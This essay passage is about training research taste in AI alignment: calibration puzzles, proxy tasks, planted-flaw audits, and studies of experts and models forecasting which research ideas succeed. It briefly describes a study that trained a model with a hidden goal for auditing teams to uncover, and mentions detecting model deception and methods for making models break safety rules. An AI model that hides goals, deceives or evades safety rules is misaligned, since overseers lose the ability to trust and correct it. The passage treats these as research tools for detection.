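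A calibrated person making nine such predictions would expect to be right about six times (8 × 0.7 + 0.6 = 6.2). If the predictions were independent, the chance of nine failures would be 0.3⁸ × 0.4, or about 1 in 38,000. The Brier score is 0.48, almost twice as bad as saying 50% every time.

The predictions were not independent, though, because each person made three about the same level, probably with the same misunderstanding. If each person's three predictions count as one, the chance that all of them fail rises to 0.3³, or about 3%. That is still low, but it is based on three people in an informal test, and Arnold did not know whether they had any calibration training. The puzzles were also artificial. Arnold notes that puzzles are more deliberately misleading than nature, but still mostly easier and clearer than real scientific problems.

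A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One person's first plan worked. Another person's plan failed, but they had given it a suitably low chance of success. A third person made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance, and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were, even though they had expected to be surprised.

The junior researchers' reasoning is more informative than the odds. Some said that they would not normally have thought their assumption likely, but that the level was impossible without it. They had judged the assumption probably true because they needed it to be. Researchers can make the same mistake when planning an agenda, for instance by assuming that future models will be easy to interpret because the plan fails otherwise. An exercise that exposes this habit in an hour could be worth doing even if skill at the game never transfers to research.

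Another commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* doubted that alignment should put feedback first. Feedback loops work well in engineering, where people know what they are aiming for and can measure how close they are. In early science, much of the work is finding out what to aim for, and the commenter thought a feedback-first attitude could do harm there. This is a good reason not to choose research problems only for how soon they give answers, but it's a weaker objection to spending a few afternoons on puzzles.

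### Research designed to give answers

Some researchers choose projects partly for the feedback they provide. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues recommend testing work on proxy tasks. A team starts with its ultimate goal, such as catching deception in future models. It then picks a task on which it can measure progress now, such as detecting when a current model gives an answer it has the information to know is false.

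The score researchers used for sparse autoencoders was also a proxy, but it measured how well a tool reproduced a model's activity. A proxy task measures whether the tool helps someone do a job better than a simpler method would. Nanda's team came to prefer probes after comparisons of this kind. However, a method that catches the clumsy falsehoods of today's models may still miss a more capable model's falsehoods. Researchers can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by using several dissimilar tasks and holding some back while they develop the method.

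Researchers can also create a question with a known answer by planting a flaw in a model. When Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to find it, they could check each team's answer because they had chosen the goal. Of these methods, this is the closest to Hogarth and Soyer's simulations. An investigator can predict which technique will uncover the flaw, try it, and know within days whether the prediction was right. With enough models and different flaws, investigators could build a track record.

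Such tests need some models with no planted flaw, because otherwise an investigator who always reports a problem will look excellent. Suppose an investigator examines ten flawed models and ten clean ones, and reports a flaw in nine of the flawed models and six of the clean ones. They have found 90% of the flaws, but only 9 of their 15 reports, or 60%, are correct. Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise by accident in ordinary training. If deliberate training leaves traces that accidental flaws lack, investigators will learn to look for those traces, and the learning setting will differ systematically from the target (Case E).

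### Faster experiments with AI agents

AI agents now shorten some of these feedback loops by doing part of the experimental work. For example, agents in the study by Yueh-Han and colleagues developed and tested training methods for known alignment failures.

Agents help most with tactical taste. A researcher who can delegate an afternoon's work to an agent can test more hunches in a week, including ones that would not have justified an afternoon of their own time. Agents can also speed up work on proxy tasks, where researchers can see from a score whether a change helped. They help much less with strategic taste, because although an agent may finish an experiment overnight, the researcher still has to wait to see whether a research direction is fruitful. More computing power also will not show how a system that does not yet exist would behave.

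Faster experiments can also mislead researchers who trust them too readily. Suppose half of a researcher's ideas are good and a sound experiment always identifies them, but in 20% of experiments an agent makes a coding error that hides any effect. Of every 100 ideas, 50 fail because they are bad and 10 fail because of the error. One in six of the apparent failures is a good idea, and a researcher who drops it may never find out. Running more experiments at the same error rate would not lower that proportion. Testing the agent's code first on a case where the researcher already knows the answer would catch many of these errors.

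## Do the substitutes train the right judgment?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) found that panels of experts did no better than a coin toss at guessing which ideas would work, even though experienced AI researchers have read hundreds of papers and run many experiments.

### Can experts tell which idea will win?

Wen and colleagues took ideas and their results from conference papers. Each question described a research goal and two ideas, such as two ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules, with the results left out. It asked which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks, and the correct answer was the one that did better on more of them.

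The 25 experts worked on language models and had published about 19 papers each on average. Five experts covered each of five topics, including alignment, and spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic in hindsight raised this only to 60.0%. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of the full test set of 1,585. Every test pair included at least one idea that appeared after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

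Training could not have raised the model to 77% unless the descriptions contained some clues about which idea would win. The experts had probably seen too few outcomes to learn those clues. A researcher who ran one such comparison a week would need 115 years to see 6,000.

The model learned from outcomes alone, without explanations. When Wen and colleagues trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the right answer, it did no better than before. They suspect that much of this reasoning was unsound, because the model had started near chance and was often right by luck. Researchers who review their own projects also risk learning from unsound reasoning, since a prediction can come true for reasons they never considered.

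Had the experts learned the wrong lesson, or hardly any lesson? If they had all absorbed the same mistake, they should have agreed with each other and scored well below 50%. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which sounds high. But each expert's own vote helps to make the majority. If five people vote by tossing coins, there are 32 equally likely results: 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two. The average share of voters in the majority is therefore

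(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / (32 × 5) ≈ 69%

The experts agreed only slightly more than that, which suggests that the problem was scarce feedback more than a shared misconception. But they had at least one misleading habit. Wen and colleagues found that people often favoured mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work.

With only 45 pairs, the panels' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%, and the model beat them by just seven pairs. These pairs were also harder than most, since the model did worse on them than on the full set. All the pairs came from published papers, in which a new method usually beats the older ones it is compared with. The model's accuracy did not depend on which idea was newer, but Wen and colleagues could not rule out that it used some other superficial feature. They also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects. It got 21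 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), supports the view that there is something to learn. After training on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, a model much smaller than GPT-5 picked the idea that scored better 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. The study did not test people, and it excluded pairs with nearly equal scores, which are the hardest to judge.

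Recent models can make useful predictions without special training, at least about small experiments. In October 2026, in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five models to predict how 288 ideas would change the scores on eight machine-learning tasks. The models saw the existing code, its score and the proposed change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues estimate that picking the idea the model predicted would help most from a list would achieve about 70% of the gain from picking the best one.

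This is tactical taste, in a setting where feedback is already quick, since no run took more than 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once and had no human forecasters for comparison. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, so accuracy on one task didn't reliably predict accuracy on another.

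Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. Well-calibrated forecasts would show the same pattern, because forecasters who are unsure should predict smaller changes. For each unit of real change, Opus 5.5's predictions moved by 0.61. With an R² of 0.49, perfectly calibrated predictions would have moved by just 0.49, so the model's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme. Likewise, if researchers check their own forecasts and find that their biggest successes always exceeded them, that alone does not mean they are too pessimistic.

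### Ratings of untried ideas

A mentor can rate dozens of ideas in an afternoon, but the ratings help only if experts can judge an idea by reading it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI agent the other 24. Each project took about 103 hours. Reviewers had already scored the written ideas, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

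| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before researchers carried them out, and lower on all four afterward. With only 43 projects, the later differences could be due to chance. The evidence for the drop is much clearer, because the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

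The first reviewers had systematically overrated the AI ideas, so a student who learned from their scores would have learned to write ideas that look good on paper. The human ideas mostly kept their average scores, but that doesn't mean reviewers could tell the good ones from the bad. Si and colleagues found that an idea's score beforehand was usually only weakly related to its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the rest.

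That relationship is probably weak partly because of noise. The later scores are opinions too, and only one researcher carried out each idea, so poor execution could have lowered a good idea's score. A mentor who knows the topic well and can ask questions may also judge ideas better than a reviewer.

AI safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After it, agreement rose to 68%, counting only scores given with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the other pair, so the rise did not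 come simply from partners persuading each other.

To build a benchmark for AI models, they then kept only proposals that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 comparisons with an estimated 77% agreement between researchers. Claude Fable 5 made the same choice as the researchers in 60% of them.

The 53% figure is discouraging for anyone who plans to learn taste from one mentor, because another mentor might have taught them something different. But it may exaggerate the problem, since some researchers had misread a proposal, and proposals that one model wrote in answer to the same question may have been hard to rank. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The improvement after discussion supports Olah's advice to talk through disagreements with a mentor as well as collecting ratings.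 Baig and colleagues compared opinions with other opinions, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the researchers were right.

Szegedy said his mentors had dismissed most of his best ideas. Sergey Gorbunov, another contributor to *Research Taste Exercises*, also distrusts mentors' opinions. He advises students not to listen to their advisers or other established researchers, who have their own agendas, though he jokes that students could use this advice to reject the advice itself.

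Olah replied to Szegedy with a warning about survivorship bias, and there is a related reason for caution. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 are good. A mentor approves 10 ideas, including 4 good ones, and rejects the other 90, including 6 good ones. The mentor has rejected most of the good ideas, which matches what Szegedy remembers. Yet an approved idea had a 40% chance of being good and a rejected one less than 7%, so the mentor's opinion was useful. Still, a researcher who always followed it would lose six good ideas and, as in Hogarth's Case C, never find out that they were good.

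Olah also worries that students who bend their interests to please an adviser tend to produce compromises and get little chance to develop their own taste. He suggests they either move to a group that shares their interests or adopt their current group's interests for a while and try to choose well within them.

### What popularity rewards

Citations offer far more feedback than any mentor could. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. They built about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair was cited more. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%.

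The training also made models better at predicting which papers would get higher scores from peer reviewers and more attention online. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned something general about scientific value. But the models may instead have learned what gets noticed, which would help with all three predictions. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss work whose influence comes late. They also did not test the ideas their models proposed. *TastyBench*, which measures taste by how quickly papers gain citations, also says that citations are probably a flawed proxy.

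Citations could be especially misleading in a small field such as alignment, because papers on popular approaches have far more specialists to cite them. A researcher who learned taste from citation counts would learn to choose the most popular approach, whether or not it addressed the right problem.

Peer reviewers can judge a narrower quality, the soundness of a proposal. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,099 proposals based on submissions to a machine-learning conference, along with reviewers' scores for soundness. Practising on these could teach someone to spot a faulty method but would not teach them which questions matter, because a sound project can answer a trivial question.

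Another possible signal is what other researchers choose to do next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. On ideas, the proposals matched papers from 2026 only 18% as well as those papers matched each other.

Zhong and colleagues say that a close match to human ideas does not by itself mean high quality, and their results support this. Of the six models they tested, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating from expert reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, yet its rating of 46.9 was close to the human papers' 49.5.

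Reviewers thought that AI proposals with no human counterpart were less likely to succeed than those with one. But they did not know which proposals would work, and Si and colleagues' results give reason to doubt such predictions. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so prejudice against AI writing could have affected their scores.

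Predicting what the field will do next could help a researcher avoid duplicating other people's work. But a researcher who learned taste this way would also learn the field's mistakes, possibly including the drift towards easy questions that Wentworth describes.

### Can quick feedback harm early science?

Most of these studies test how well people or models judge existing ideas. The commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* who objected to putting feedback first was more concerned with how researchers find the right question, and gave Darwin as an example. When Darwin set out on the *Beagle*, he assumed, like almost all naturalists then, that species were permanent. The commenter finds it hard to see what feedback would have led him to ask whether they changed. Darwin did make predictions he could check, for example about rock formations he had not yet reached, and the commenter accepts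 that this may have trained him to notice details others missed.

According to the critic, early science often means staying confused for years about a question that is hard to explain to colleagues or funders. A demand for quick feedback pushes researchers to abandon such questions or to replace them too soon with the nearest precise ones. The critic thinks alignment is at this early stage, because researchers have no precise, agreed definitions of ideas such as agency and deception. For example, a researcher who wonders what it would mean for an AI system to deceive someone might settle for counting its false statements. The counts would provide plenty of feedback, but the researcher might never return to the original question.

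Arnold replied that his exercises were for training researchers, not for deciding what they should work on. He agreed that choosing research problems for their clear feedback would go wrong, but thought people were already doing this. He thought they moved towards machine-learning experiments, and neglected harder problems, because clear results make it easier to show that they are doing something real. The usual alternative is to explore a direction for months or years and hope that one's taste is good. Arnold wanted to give people a better option by teaching them to invent ways to get feedback on vague problems without losing what made those problems important. He considered physics puzzles inadequate for this, and said he would consider the project a failure if it had not produced much better exercises within six months.

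A second critic said that people who practise with quick feedback usually choose trivial problems, such as simple video games, and guessed that the skills would mostly transfer to other trivial problems. But the critic offered the physicist Michael Faraday as a counterexample, because he got excellent feedback from his experiments and was very good at finding new questions. The critic had not worked out why Faraday's work seemed so much closer than physics puzzles to what alignment needs.

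One possible reason is that Faraday was experimenting on the thing he wanted to understand. An unexpected result could lead him to a question nobody had asked, whereas a puzzle's question is set in advance. If so, quick experiments on AI models may do more for strategic taste than puzzles, as long as researchers follow up the surprises. But Faraday is a single, famous case, and other experimenters may have had equally good feedback without finding anything worth remembering.

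Arnold has proposed an experiment with hard problems from different fields. To answer his critics, he would have to include some problems where participants must find the question themselves.
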